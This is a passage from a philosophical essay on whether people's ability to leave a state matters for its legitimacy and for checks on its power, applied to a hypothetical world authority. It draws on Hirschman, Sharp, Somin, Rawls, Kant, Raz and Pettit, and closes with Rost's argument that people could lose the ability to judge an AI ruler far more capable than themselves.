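Under a world authority, resident alien status would be less attractive than Walzer intended. Its main advantage is exemption from wars that do not threaten the society's survival, and an authority with no foreign rivals would have few such wars to fight. People who refused to consent would therefore give up their vote for almost no benefit.

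A harsher scheme would deny them services such as parks, student loans, social security and state schools. Klosko thinks fairness would require exceptions for their children, lower taxes and permission to organise substitutes. With those concessions, some people might well prefer to refuse, particularly libertarians who think the government should not provide these services. They would still benefit from public order and national defence, which a state cannot easily withhold from individual residents.

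In the harshest scheme, which Klosko calls "Hobbes's choice", people who refuse to consent also lose police protection, so the police ignore their call if someone robs them. They might have to wear special clothing so that officers know not to help them, and criminals would soon learn to recognise it. Nearly everyone would consent under this threat. The scheme also appears to satisfy the independence condition, because the state seems only to be returning people to a life without government.

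Klosko objects that people in a state of nature may defend themselves by forming protective associations or attacking someone who seems about to attack them. A functioning state cannot permit this on its territory without losing its control over the use of force. But if it restricts people's self-defence, it makes them more vulnerable than they would be in the state of nature, and a promise they make to escape that danger is coerced.

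The dilemma would be worse for a world authority. An association strong enough to defend itself against the authority would be an independent power, so there would again be somewhere outside the authority's rule. A weaker association could protect its members only as far as the authority allowed. In a true state of nature, people could also farm or build on land that nobody governed. An authority that claimed the whole planet would have deprived them of that land, so to return them to the state of nature it would have to give up some territory as well as withdraw its services.

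### Land for people who refuse

Beran proposed a "dissenters' territory" as an alternative for people who will not consent to their state. Klosko dismisses the idea quickly, complaining that Beran says little about what the territory would be like. Moving there would have all the disadvantages of emigration and the stigma of living in a place set aside for dissenters. Beran also wanted to let groups secede, but Klosko thinks this would help only people who live among a majority that wants to secede with them.

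Some of this could change with the quality of the territory. Fertile land with a port, open to trade and family visits, would be a more reasonable alternative than a patch of desert. But if a world authority chose the site, it would also decide how hard it was to refuse consent, and it could get nearly everyone to consent by choosing a bad site. Who would rule the territory is a more fundamental problem. If the authority kept final control, people who moved there would still be under it. If it gave up that control, the territory would be outside its rule, and staying under the authority might again be evidence of consent.

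In *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, Otsuka (2006) summarises a more ambitious scheme from his book *Libertarianism without Inequality*. His political voluntarism is the view that legitimate authority comes only from the free, rational and informed consent of each person governed. He accepts that Locke's version of tacit consent is defective because leaving is too great a hardship for many people and the parties bargain from unequal positions.

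His remedy begins with a rule that a person may acquire land and other natural resources only if she leaves enough for everyone else to have an equally advantageous share. Shares are equally advantageous if they give everyone the same opportunity for welfare, so a person with disabilities might receive more than someone without them. With such a share, anyone who rejected every existing society could buy a plot outside any society's jurisdiction and declare it a sovereign territory of one. If no suitable ungoverned land remained, she could secede.

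Otsuka admits that this would not be enough for most people, because no amount of land makes a solitary life nearly as good as life in society. They would also need a wide range of political societies to choose from, with different laws, cultures and mixtures of town and country, and enough resources to move between them and flourish. He therefore favours a confederation of small, self-governing cities, towns and regions. Otsuka thinks that if someone with all these options stayed in one society, we could reasonably conclude that she consented to its government rather than merely resigned herself to it.

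This is a good answer to Hume's complaint about the poor artisan, who would have both money and places to go. It works less well for the authority above the societies. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Otsuka places a possibly global "inter-political governing body" over them to protect self-ownership and the equal division of resources. Nobody has to consent to this body. Otsuka justifies it by arguing that there would be "disorder and chaos" without it, and describes it as the bare minimum of non-voluntary obligation. The reviewer thinks this minimum is fairly substantial, since the body would presumably use force to uphold these principles.

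Enforcing equal shares across generations would take considerable power. Otsuka would abolish the right to leave property to one's heirs and severely limit parents' gifts to their children, so some authority would have to stop families from passing on their land. People who had seceded on their own would have to respect the same principles. Otsuka's scheme could therefore give people a real choice of local government, but it would do so by placing them all under a common authority that none could refuse.

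The philosopher Chris Bertram (2003) raised a similar difficulty in *Libertarianism without inequality (5)*, a blog post on Otsuka's book. He argued that if practical necessity can give a supranational body authority without consent, it might do the same for many existing states. Otsuka replied in the comments that people have a stringent right not to be governed without their consent, which only extreme necessity can override. He compared it to the right to keep one's kidneys, which others might override if taking a kidney were the only way to stop a disease from killing millions. He thought that actual states systematically violate the right to consent and should become much more voluntary in the longer term, but that their citizens should not all suddenly stop obeying, because the resulting anarchy would be worse.

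If this reply is right, a world authority might be entitled to prevent catastrophe without anyone's consent, but it would have no obvious claim to a singleton's wider powers, such as setting everyone's taxes. The reply also means that Otsuka's theory supports the no-outside argument at the highest level of government, where he relies on necessity because he cannot rely on consent.

### Leaving a digital platform

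A similar dispute concerns rule by companies that run social media, search engines and AI systems. Lazar (2024) argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that these companies govern their users when they decide which communications and actions their systems allow. One objection is that this power needs little justification because users can easily leave for a competitor. Lazar gives three replies about platforms, and each has a counterpart for a world authority.

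One person's agreement may make no difference to whether an arrangement affects her. If enough other people share their data with a company, the effects may reach someone who refuses to share hers. Her agreement would then show only that she would rather suffer those effects with the small benefits of joining than without them. Similarly, if nearly everyone accepted a world authority, someone who held out would still live under it. Even an express oath might show only that she wanted the benefits of citizenship, so the problem applies to voluntary promises as well as to tacit consent.

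Lazar's second reply is that staying confers authority only if there is a reasonable alternative, and a choice between two awful regimes confers authority on neither. Leaving all algorithmic systems is too burdensome for most people, so they need another platform that supports the same relationships and is well governed. Even moving between platforms can be difficult. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) cites an argument that users who cannot take their data with them may become locked in to a service and lose bargaining power. Lazar adds that a badly run platform should not gain authority merely because a better one exists, since it would benefit from the other's good conduct without sharing the burdens. On this view, the number of states matters less than whether any of them is a decent place to go. The argument from exit therefore also needs a separate account of what makes a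 government acceptable.

His third reply is that freedom from interference is not all that matters. A ruler who tells people to "take it or leave it" does not treat them as equals, and they do not shape the terms of their common life if their only influence is the threat to leave. Both points would hold even if people could leave without any loss or difficulty.

Lazar thinks the opportunity to resist is a better basis for authority than the opportunity to leave. If people can oppose their rulers, both through elections and outside official channels, without great personal sacrifice, and choose not to, their choice implies some endorsement. This is the most promising challenge to the second premise, because people can resist without having anywhere else to live. Under a world authority that tolerated strikes, protest and disobedience, opponents could act differently from supporters. Lazar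 claims only that people's choice not to resist can help confer authority, which is a weaker claim than that each of them has consented.

But an authority could remove the opportunity to disobey as well. Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual society where software makes breaking the rules impossible. Nobody there can steal or send a forbidden message, and the designers need not tell anyone what the rules are. Ordinary law has to be public and depends on many people choosing to comply, so they can also refuse. Lazar doubts that existing technology or its likely extensions could achieve such complete control. If a world authority did achieve it, its subjects' obedience would be no better evidence of consent than their staying, since they could neither disobey nor leave.

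## Exit as a check on power

The possibility of leaving may restrain rulers even if staying doesn't prove consent. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) described leaving and complaining as the two main ways members respond to an organisation that disappoints them. He thought economists had neglected complaint and political scientists had neglected departure. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, applied the idea to governments, starting with eighteenth-century writers who noticed that wealth had become easier to move. Montesquieu observed that merchants could send their fortunes abroad by bill of exchange, a written order to pay, so rulers could no longer seize wealth at will and had to govern more wisely than they might have intended. Adam Smith contrasted the landowner, who is tied to the country where his estate lies, with the owner of capital, who is "properly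 a citizen of the world" and will move his money to escape a burdensome tax. The French statesman Turgot hoped emigration would have the same effect, and predicted in 1778 that the refuge America offered would force European governments to be just.

A government that is losing people may improve conditions or stop them from leaving. In the late 1950s, about 15 of every 1,000 people left Ireland each year, and in 1958 the country adopted a national plan to develop the economy and keep people at home. Emigration fell in the 1960s, although Hirschman left open whether the plan or Britain's weakening economy was responsible. East Germany faced a similar outflow and built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Exit therefore restrains only rulers who cannot easily block it. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (2025), a study of East German emigration, reports that 79% of autocracies restrict foreign travel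 or emigration to some degree, compared with 4% of democracies.

### Does exit weaken voice?

Hirschman worried that exit could weaken voice, because the people who leave are often those who would have complained. Many socialists, anarchists and reformers were among the Europeans who emigrated to America before the First World War. A study of Italy in the decade before the war found that the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher. But Hirschman also suggested that these departures might have helped democracy. Several European states extended the vote during the same period, perhaps because doing so felt safer once many of the discontented had left.

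If there were no other polity to move to, the discontented would all have to stay. That might strengthen the opposition, but it would also rule out exile, one of the milder ways of dealing with opponents. Hirschman remarked that authoritarian regimes deported their enemies in "their more humane moments". A world authority would have to tolerate its opponents, persuade them or imprison them.

In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) revised his view that people mainly use exit and voice as alternatives. After Hungary opened its border in 1989, East Germans began to leave for the West in large numbers, which encouraged others to protest. Some demonstrators shouted that they wanted to get out and others that they were staying, meaning that the government would have to change. The flight and the demonstrations together brought down the regime.

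*A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* finds signs of this pattern several years earlier. East Germany relaxed its emigration rules in late 1983, and about 65,200 additional people left. The study compares crime before and after the reform in counties that lost more people and counties that lost fewer. Crime at first fell in the counties with high emigration, which is consistent with the regime having let troublemakers go. But some years later, more people in those counties tried to cross the border illegally. Emigrants' friends and relatives had new ties to the West, and neighbours had learned that open defiance helped people get an exit visa. An internal government report estimated that each permitted departure produced one or two new applicants.

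East Germans had an unusually good alternative, since West Germany was larger, richer and ready to accept them as citizens. Under a world authority, people could still march, but no mass departure could set off the marches or show hesitant neighbours how many others were dissatisfied. A general strike might have some of the same effects, if the authority still needed the strikers' labour.

### How much a ruler can take

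A simple example shows how exit limits a ruler. Suppose life at home is worth 100 to a woman before her ruler takes anything. Life abroad would be worth 60, and moving would cost her 15, so leaving is worth 45. She will stay as long as the ruler leaves her at least 45, which means he can take up to 55. In general, the most he can take is:

value of life at home − (value of life abroad − cost of moving)

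If life abroad improved to 80, the ruler could take only 35 from his subject. If he instead built a wall that raised her cost of leaving to 40, he could take 80. Foreign governments can help him without meaning to, because if none of them will admit her, the quality of life in their countries doesn't limit what he can take.

The option to leave limits how much a ruler can take, and voice may reduce what he takes below that limit. In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, an organisation's leaders can choose policies that keep members from leaving. Members who make the effort to organise gain a share of the surplus that their staying creates, which the leaders would otherwise keep.

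If there is nowhere else to go, the ruler no longer has to leave her with 45, and only voice or revolt limits what he can take. Suppose a revolt would cost her 20 and have an even chance of winning back the full 100. If it failed, she would have nothing. Revolt is then worth 30 to her on average, so the ruler can take 70. If better surveillance cut the chance of success to one in five, revolt would be worth nothing and he could take everything. The automated armies that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would lower the chance further. A ruler who wanted revenue would probably stop short of ruining her, since ruined people produce little, but that protects her only while he needs what she produces.

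Exit can also protect people who could not easily leave. Suppose the ruler has ten subjects, of whom five can move at a cost of 15 and five at a cost of 40. If he must charge everyone the same, he can take 55 from all ten and collect 550, or take 80 and keep only the five less mobile subjects, collecting 400. He will choose 55, and the less mobile subjects each save 25 because the others could leave. But if he can charge the two groups different amounts, he will take 55 from the mobile subjects and 80 from the rest. Laws that treat everyone alike therefore help extend the protection of exit to less mobile subjects.

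Internal exit does not limit the power of the highest authority. Suppose life is equally good in two regions, North and South, and moving between them costs 15. If South charges a regional levy of 10, North can charge up to 25 before its people leave. If everyone in both regions must also pay a common levy of 30, nobody can avoid it by moving, and North's limit is still 25. Both would remain true if the common levy rose to 60. Competition between regions might even leave more for the common authority to take. If North had to cut its levy by 15 to keep its people, the authority could raise its own by 15 without making them any more likely to revolt. The same reasoning applies to censorship or conscription, which people can escape by moving only if the other region does not impose them too.

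### Exit and equality

In the example, exit affects what people can keep. Sharp (2023), in *The Right to Emigrate*, argues that it also affects whether people stand as equals to those who rule them. He accepts that people need a right to emigrate to escape persecution and to pursue the lives they want, but thinks these reasons are incomplete.

Sharp uses two imaginary cases to isolate what is missing. In the first, Canada justly annexes the United States and then forbids anyone to leave. The people of Greater Canada have far more room to move than Canadians had before, yet the ban seems in one respect just as wrong as it would have been in the smaller country. In the second, the world consists of a few tiny Microlands and one vast state, Macroland, which lets nobody in or out. The Microlanders lose many more opportunities than the Macrolanders do, but he thinks there is something especially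 wrong with confining the Macrolanders to their own state.

If Macroland absorbed the Microlands, its people could move anywhere on the planet. They would have no fewer places to go, but on Sharp's view they would have lost any chance of leaving this particular state's power. The two cases are slightly weaker evidence about a world state than they first appear, because part of what seems wrong in them may be the ban, which a world state would not need. Sharp argues that an impassable wall with no guards would also be wrong. But somebody would have built that wall, whereas a world state founded by treaty might never have stopped anyone from leaving.

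Sharp's explanation of the wrong draws on the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that much political thought rests on a concern that nobody should stand above or below anyone else. As Sharp presents the view, one person can be another's superior by having power over her, by having authority to command her, or by receiving greater regard. Such differences are less objectionable if they are brief, limited or easy to avoid, but the state's power is none of these. Democracy reduces the problem but does not remove it, since representatives and officials still have far more power than the people they govern, and the rich have more influence than the poor.

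Sharp builds two arguments on this. The remedial argument concerns people who actually leave. A woman who cannot make her marriage equal can end the inequality by divorcing, and a citizen can likewise end her subjection to particular rulers by emigrating. Her leaving may not help her compatriots, but she had her own claim not to be anyone's inferior.

According to the constitutive argument, the option to leave matters even for people who never use it. An unequal marriage is worse in a society that forbids divorce than in one where divorce is easy, even if the husband and wife behave the same way in both. Kolodny makes a similar point about a slavery contract that the worker can leave at will: "it is not clear in what sense one really is a slave". Sharp concludes that the freedom to leave makes a state's power less like a master's, though he does not think it excuses political inequality.

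One objection echoes Simmons's remark that everyone has to live in some state: emigrants never escape state power as such. Sharp has several replies, and all of them lose much of their force if there is only one state:

- Each person has a claim against her own rulers in particular, even if she would have rulers elsewhere. Under a world state she would keep the claim, but she could not satisfy it by leaving.
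- It is worse to be unable to escape a particular boss than to need some boss or other. With one state, these come to the same thing.
- A believable threat to leave gives people bargaining power. Nobody could make the threat.
- Some states are less unequal than others. There would be no other state to compare or choose.

Sharp accepts part of this implication in a footnote. He says equality gives us "some reason to prefer a world of states to a world state", but he doubts that this reason is decisive, because a world state might have benefits, including for equality, that outweigh the loss. His caution is reasonable, because he identifies a drawback that even a well-run world democracy would have but does not weigh it against preventing war or ending extreme poverty.

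Republican philosophers hold that someone who depends on a master's will is less free, however much the master lets them do. Pettit (2026) defends this tradition against Kolodny in *Domination and Subordination*. By its standard, even a gentle world ruler would make everyone less free if nobody could control or escape that ruler.

### Refuge, comparison and rescue

The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues against world government in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017) and in a later essay for the Cato Institute. He supports free trade and a strong presumption in favour of open borders, but opposes a world state because he values people's ability to choose a government by moving, which he calls foot voting. A single ballot almost never changes an election, so voters have little reason to study the issues, whereas someone deciding where to live will almost certainly get what she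 chooses and so has good reason to learn about it.

Like Bostrom, Somin points out that other states serve as refuges, as examples and as possible rescuers. Some of these roles would be easier to replace under a world government than others. If that government were bad, nobody could flee to countries like the United States, Canada or Australia, which have taken in many people from oppressive regimes.

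People under a world government would also lose the ability to compare it with other governments. States now compete for workers and investment, and they copy each other's successes. Somin thinks the example of the West helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe, and that Spain and Portugal's turn to democracy probably encouraged Latin America's. A world government could preserve some basis for comparison by keeping different societies within itself, as Bostrom suggested, and its subjects could still read history. But a ruler who feared comparisons would have a strong motive to make those societies alike and rewrite the history books.

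Outside rescue would be the hardest to replace. Foreign armies overthrew the Nazi regime, and a force inside a unified order could do the same only if it were strong enough to defeat the common authority. But outside powers can also keep oppressive governments in place. Soviet domination helped do this in East Germany, and East Germans could rebel successfully only once that domination had eased. Most of Somin's examples are cases in which other polities helped, so they exaggerate what the average oppressed population gains from having other polities around.

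Somin relies partly on *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in which the economist Bryan Caplan treats a permanent totalitarian world order as a possible global catastrophe. In an excerpt on Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes last only if each generation of leaders hands power to successors who believe in the system. A totalitarian state with free neighbours has to let its future leaders learn from them, or it will fall dangerously behind. But what they learn may destroy their faith in the regime. A world government would not face this dilemma, since it would have no rivals to keep up with. Somin adds, following Caplan, that technology might help rulers live longer, screen successors for loyalty and detect conspiracies.

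In Caplan's argument, comparison matters more than Somin's list suggests, because it influences rulers as well as their subjects. A rival's success could persuade the next leader to reform even if no subject escaped and no foreign army came. In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. He also thought that people who turned to world government to prevent other catastrophes might cause a worse one.

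### A one percent risk

In his Cato Institute essay, Somin illustrates the danger by supposing that a democratic world government has a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship in any given year. He calculates that this adds up to a 37% chance over a century.

The 37% is the chance that democracy survives, not the chance that it falls. A government with a 99% chance of surviving each year has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of surviving a hundred years, so the chance that it falls in that time is about 63%. A 37% chance of falling would require a yearly risk of a little under 0.5%. The corrected figure strengthens Somin's argument, but it depends on assumptions that matter more than this error.

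One assumption is that the annual risk stays the same, though it might fall as institutions aged or jump in a crisis. Somin thinks 1% a year may be too low, since much of the world's population has little or no experience of democracy. If the risk were 0.1% a year, the chance over a century would be under 10%.

The calculation also ignores recovery. Suppose that each year a democracy has a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship has a 4% chance of becoming a democracy again. In the long run, the country would be a dictatorship about a fifth of the time. If the yearly chance of recovery were only 0.5%, that share would rise to about two-thirds. The lack of other countries does the most damage by making recovery less likely, because refuge in them, comparison with them and rescue by them all help a country recover.

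The same calculation applies to any single state, so by itself it does not favour many states over one. But many states need not fail together. If ten states each had a 63% chance of falling into dictatorship during a century, and their fates were independent, the chance that all ten would fall at some point would be about 1%. Their fates would not be fully independent, since authoritarian movements spread across borders, as they did between the two world wars. Even so, unless all ten were dictatorships at once, some people would still have a state to go to that was not a dictatorship.

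### Who can leave now

Somin concedes that a world government might increase foot voting by removing the barriers that states now put up against migrants, which is a serious objection to his argument. In *Migration and Self-Determination*, he cites a Freedom House count of 2.7 billion people in 49 countries without political freedom, and says that moving abroad is almost the only chance many people have to choose their government. Most of them have no legal right to enter a free country, whether or not they should have one. A woman who cannot get a visa already has little ability to leave, so a world state would take little of it away. If her country became a region of a decent world state with free internal movement, she could leave her local rulers for the first time, and they would have to compete to keep her.

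Somin answers that many governments restrict movement inside their own borders and a world government might do so too. He also argues that the usual reasons for keeping foreigners out, such as protecting a local culture, would justify keeping out people from the next province. A world government that accepted those reasons could let every region refuse outsiders. He would prefer that existing states admit more people, by their own decision or by treaty.

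Each side is right about its own case. The trade looks better if the common authority has few powers, because people cannot escape those powers by moving.

A different objection is that exit mainly benefits people who are already powerful. Montesquieu had welcomed movable wealth as a check on tyrants, but Hirschman thought it had become a way for the rich to punish reform. When a government plans to tax large fortunes or share the gains of growth more widely, the rich can send their money abroad, or threaten to. Hirschman also partly blamed the ruin of American cities on the fact that only some residents could move away.

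Sharp replies that rich people do not usually flee when taxes rise slightly, because much of their success depends on where they live. States could also reduce the bargaining power of the rich by taxing large fortunes on departure, and increase everyone else's by helping poorer people pay to move and learn a language.

A world authority would not have to worry about capital flight. Somin considers this a danger, citing a proposed 15% minimum tax on multinational companies, which he thinks a world government could impose at that rate or higher. People who want to tax the rich more heavily would see the same power as an advantage. But the rich would still have political influence if they could not leave. Hirschman expected owners of capital in the largest countries, who feel they have "no place else to go", to try harder to influence public opinion and policy. He thought they would also accept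 some reforms to show that the system could improve. Under a world authority, everyone who can now threaten to move their money abroad would have a reason to spend it on politics, while people without money would have only their votes, their numbers and whatever work the authority still needed from them.

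## Whether a government can be legitimate without exit

Several major theories of legitimacy base a government's right to rule on what it does for its subjects, how much control they have over it, or what they think of it, rather than on their freedom to leave. If one of these theories is right, a world authority could be legitimate even though nobody could leave it.

### Terms that everyone could accept

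Rawls (2005), in *Political Liberalism*, contrasts the authority of a state with that of a church. A believer who has liberty of conscience can leave her church, so if she remains, she accepts its authority freely. But by the time she could use a right to emigrate, her society has given her a language, a culture and most of her attachments. These ties are normally so strong that the right to leave does not make her acceptance of the state's authority free. Hume made a similar point about the poor artisan, but Rawls's also applies to people who can afford to move.

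Rawls therefore defines legitimacy without relying on exit. In his view, a government uses its power legitimately if it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse, for reasons they can all understand. He also works out his principles of justice for an imagined closed society, which people enter only by birth and leave only by death. He assumes this to simplify the problem, but it would be true in a world with no other polity to move to.

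Rawls also denies that a state is a kind of club. The Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post *Libertarianism, Liberalism* (2012) quotes his objection that libertarians replace a uniform public law with "a network of private agreements". The right to resign does much to protect a club's members, but on Rawls's view the state supplies the shared law under which people form clubs and resign from them.

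A world authority could meet Rawls's standard only if reasonable people from every religious and political tradition could endorse its constitution. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls argued that liberal societies should tolerate "decent" societies that are not liberal, provided they respect basic human rights and let people emigrate. A single world constitution would have to impose liberal rights on the members of those societies or weaken those rights for everyone else. Anyone whose objections the authority dismissed as unreasonable would have no other country where she could live by her convictions.

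### Kant's duty and Kant's fear

Kant held that people have a duty to live under law whether or not they have agreed to it. *Institutionalising Kant's Political Philosophy* (Ulas 2021) traces this duty to each person's innate right to be independent of other people's choices, as far as everyone else can be equally independent. Property threatens this right. A woman who fences a field claims that everyone else must keep off it, although nobody gave her the authority to impose that duty. Her neighbours may also disagree about where the boundary runs, and she has no assurance that they will respect her land if she respects theirs. A legislature can make the rules on everyone's behalf, courts can settle the boundary, and an executive can provide the assurance.

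A person who lives among others but refuses to join a state leaves them at the mercy of her private judgement. Kant's argument therefore supports a duty to live under some state, so a world authority that denied its subjects a lawless territory to settle in together would not take away anything they were entitled to.

Kant scholars disagree about whether states have the same duty as individuals to leave their lawless condition, which states would do by joining a world government. Katrin Flikschuh argues that the comparison fails because a state, unlike a person, already has a sovereign will, and would give up its distinctive moral standing by submitting to a higher sovereign. Ulas replies that the case for a mere league of states fails once we consider the right of asylum seekers. Kant allowed a community to turn a visitor away only if it could do so "without destroying him". A world government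 could make every region accept refugees from the others, but people fleeing the world government itself would have no foreign community to ask for asylum.

Kant also feared a universal monarchy, which he thought would be a "soulless despotism" ending in "the graveyard of freedom". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconciles this fear with his other views by distinguishing such a monarchy, which undermines the freedom and equality of its subjects, from a world republic, which remained his ultimate ideal. On this reading, the duty to live under law could support a world authority as long as it was a republic.

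A republic can decay, however, and Kant left the subjects of a bad government with few remedies. According to Pettit's *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Kant held that even under a tyrannical government people have only the freedom of the pen, meaning they may try to persuade the ruler but may not call for a change of regime. Pettit mentions that the philosopher Arthur Ripstein reads Kant more favourably. On the stricter reading, the subjects of a world despot could neither leave nor resist. Kant explains well why people need law, but his explanation of why they must keep obeying whoever supplies it is much weaker.

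### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate for a person if she acts better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by relying on her own judgement. Someone who wants to avoid spreading a disease, for example, may do better by following public health rules than by making up her own. She need not have consented to the authority or be able to leave it. A world authority could probably pass this test on problems that people cannot solve separately, such as pandemics and arms races.

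Under Raz's test, a government's authority can vary by person and subject. A pharmacologist may know more than the government about drug safety, in which case its rules on that subject may have no authority over her. A world authority's legitimate powers would therefore have gaps wherever individuals or regions understood their own affairs better.

Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that people can apply this test without understanding an authority's reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. That means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which would be harder with no independent societies to observe. If a world authority said that it alone was preventing a world war, nobody could easily check.

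Pettit has a more basic objection to theories that justify a government by its benefits, among which he loosely includes Raz's. Such theories would count a benevolent despot as legitimate, although on Pettit's republican view the despot's subjects would still be unfree. When Britain repealed the Stamp Act, its hated tax on the American colonies, in 1766, Parliament also claimed full power to make laws for the colonies, and the colonists resented this even though the tax had gone. Pettit does not think a virtuous ruler would be much better than a benevolent one, because people would still depend on that virtue lasting.

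A follower of Raz could answer that people also have reason to run their own lives, and that an authority does not help them by deciding matters they ought to decide for themselves. This would rule out much of what a benevolent despot does. But if the despot also decided which matters those were, its subjects would be just as dependent on its good will.

### An equal say

Democratic theories start from disagreement. According to Rost, the philosopher Thomas Christiano grounds democratic authority in public equality, the requirement that institutions treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. Voting is an example, because each voter can see that her ballot counts as much as her neighbour's. A world authority would need to give everyone an equal vote and make its workings clear enough for ordinary people to see that they had equal standing.

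Equal votes do not treat people equally if they have very different stakes in the outcome. A law on Arctic hunting might decide how an Inuit family lives and make no difference to a voter in Brazil. Such differences already exist within states, but a worldwide electorate would make them more common and more extreme.

Pettit wants people to share equally in controlling the state, and explicitly offers this as an alternative to exit. People on what he calls a "state-bound Earth" have no effective right to leave, because being free to leave one state does not entitle them to enter another. Like Lazar, he thinks a choice among bad regimes is not enough, so even open borders would not help if every state dominated its people.

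Pettit illustrates control with the example, lightly adapted here, of a woman who spends too much on weekend trips abroad. She gives a friend her passport and tells him to return it only at a week's notice. When he refuses to hand it over on a Friday, he interferes with her plans but does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions. Citizens cannot each give the state separate instructions, but Pettit thinks they can still have equal access to a system of influence that forces the state to act on considerations everyone regards as relevant. The system would include competitive elections, limits on the influence of the rich, independent auditors, courts, protest and a constitution that is hard to amend.

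Pettit proposes a tough-luck test for whether this control is strong enough. If a zoning decision lowers the value of a woman's house, she should be able to regard it as bad luck, like a natural accident, and not as the act of a hostile or indifferent master.

The passport example is an incomplete analogy, since the woman chose to give her friend his power but nobody chose to live under a state. Pettit answers that the state system is inherited from history and that no single state imposes it. If a state gave up its power, other states would probably take over its people and territory, so it has no acceptable alternative to continuing.

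A world authority could not give this answer, because it would have no rivals waiting to take over. If it prevented regions from leaving, it would be enforcing a policy that it could change. It might argue, perhaps rightly, that letting them go would bring back war, but people would then need control over that policy too. Pettit makes a similar point about rule by a robot. Unless later generations can decide whether to keep the robot, they live under the will of whoever installed it. So his theory could legitimate a world authority, but only if its people could divide or dissolve it.

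### A minority that always loses

Pettit criticises Rousseau for supposing that the majority's decision expresses the will of the people it outvotes. It is unclear how much better Pettit's own theory works for a group that loses every time. A group with an even chance of winning each vote would lose twenty in a row only about once in a million (0.5²⁰), so something other than luck would probably be responsible. That would not prove the group was mistreated, because its proposals might all be harmful. But suppose the world adopted a single weekly day of rest for efficiency, a reason everyone considers relevant. People with a different holy day would lose for an acceptable reason, and would lose again whenever the question came up.

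A world electorate would create many persistent minorities. A nation of 40 million that now governs itself would be 0.5% of a population of eight billion. Christiano argues that persistent minorities limit democratic authority, because people who always lose have little reason to believe that the system treats them as equals.

Minorities could have vetoes, but vetoes over every law could block most legislation. If a hundred groups could each veto any law, and each independently objected to 2% of proposals, only about 13% would pass (0.98¹⁰⁰). Vetoes limited to laws that mainly affect one group would block fewer proposals, but they would not help a group that objected to a law that affected everyone.

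Voice can replace exit for a minority that wants fair treatment under common rules, at least if courts and protected rights support it. But it cannot fully replace exit for a permanent minority that wants to live under different rules. Exit is also limited, because a small or scattered minority may be outvoted in every country it could move to.

### Approval without an alternative

In *Legitimacy as Affirmation*, Song bases legitimacy on citizens' actual attitudes. People may support a government because its policies benefit them, or they may support the underlying political system even when they dislike its policies. Song calls support for the system "affirmation" if it comes from a moral conviction that the system is right and proper. Song argues that, because ruling is what states do, a person who affirms her state permits it to rule her and cannot consistently reject its authority. She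 does not need to make an agreement or have anywhere else to go, but her affirmation must be free, and her obligation ends if she withdraws it.

Affirmation probably cannot create an obligation in this way. A man who praises strict parking laws and then parks illegally is a hypocrite, but his praise is not what makes his parking wrong.

Song says that if a state annexed its neighbour and the new citizens affirmed its power over them, that power would be legitimate. If Song is right, a world authority founded by force could gain the right to rule in the same way, but only over the people who affirmed it. Song cites surveys in which Americans' support for their political system was typically above 90%. Even if 90% of the world's eight billion people affirmed a world authority, it would have no permission to rule the other 800 million. They could withhold their approval but not leave, so the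 authority would have to exempt them from its laws or coerce them without a right to do so.

Simmons objects that if people's attitudes can make a state legitimate, the state could gain legitimacy by indoctrinating them. Song replies that affirmation, like consent, has no moral weight if a state obtains it by deceit, coercion or manipulation. This is a good reply, but it does not cover people who have not been deceived but have never seen an alternative. Survey researchers sometimes ask people whether they would rather live under their own system of government than any other. Song admits that a person might say yes only because she thinks the others are worse. Under a world authority, she could compare her government only with ones she had read about or imagined.

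People can judge a system by their moral principles even without another system to compare it with. Song suggests that children affirm their parents' authority, although most have never had other parents. But children later meet other families, and some change their minds. A world authority might shape its subjects' principles through its schools, so their approval would mean more if they could read honest history, visit regions with different institutions and hear critics who could speak without punishment.

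### Does less exit demand more voice?

If people cannot leave, it seems natural to demand that they have more say and that their rulers give better justifications and have less power. Rawls's contrast between church and state supports this. A church may reasonably give its members no vote, partly because they can leave, whereas a state needs a justification that all its citizens could accept. Sharp's egalitarian argument also supports it, because if people cannot easily avoid unequal power, it matters more that this power is narrow in scope and that someone higher up can control it.

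Rawls, Kant and Pettit set their standards for ordinary states without relying on exit. On their theories, a world authority would have to meet the same standard as a state like Portugal, though the standard would be harder to meet without exit. Portugal's dissidents can take refuge in neighbouring countries, and its reformers can point to those countries as examples. A world authority would have no neighbours, so it would need stronger courts, elections and protections for critics to be restrained to the same degree.

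More voice is also not always a good substitute for exit. It can give a majority more power over a minority, and it puts a heavy burden on people who are badly treated, since a woman who could emigrate by herself needs many allies to change a government. Sharp adds that people in an inferior position do not always have a duty to bear the burdens of reform. He thinks full direct democracy might remove the inequality between representatives and citizens but is probably unworkable. Tighter limits on what the common authority may do would help more directly, since people have less need to escape an authority that controls less of their lives.

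### Rulers far more capable than their subjects

These safeguards all require people to judge their rulers. Rost argues that people would lose this ability if the ruler were far more intelligent than they were. His test case is an AI system that surpasses every human institution at much of the work of government and has a limited mandate, which people must renew periodically and can revoke. He assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, and he explicitly excludes world government. His argument still matters for a world authority because it concerns what would happen to the limits on such a system.

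Under ordinary institutions, one check can work when another fails. A central bank may explain its decisions poorly, but legislators can still question its leaders, and politicians can replace them. Rost argues that the checks would no longer be independent of each other under a far more capable ruler. Citizens have to understand the ruler's reasons to accept them, evaluate its performance to hold it to account, and recognise arbitrary interference to contest it. All three checks require people to judge the ruler for themselves, so they would weaken together if people could no longer do that.

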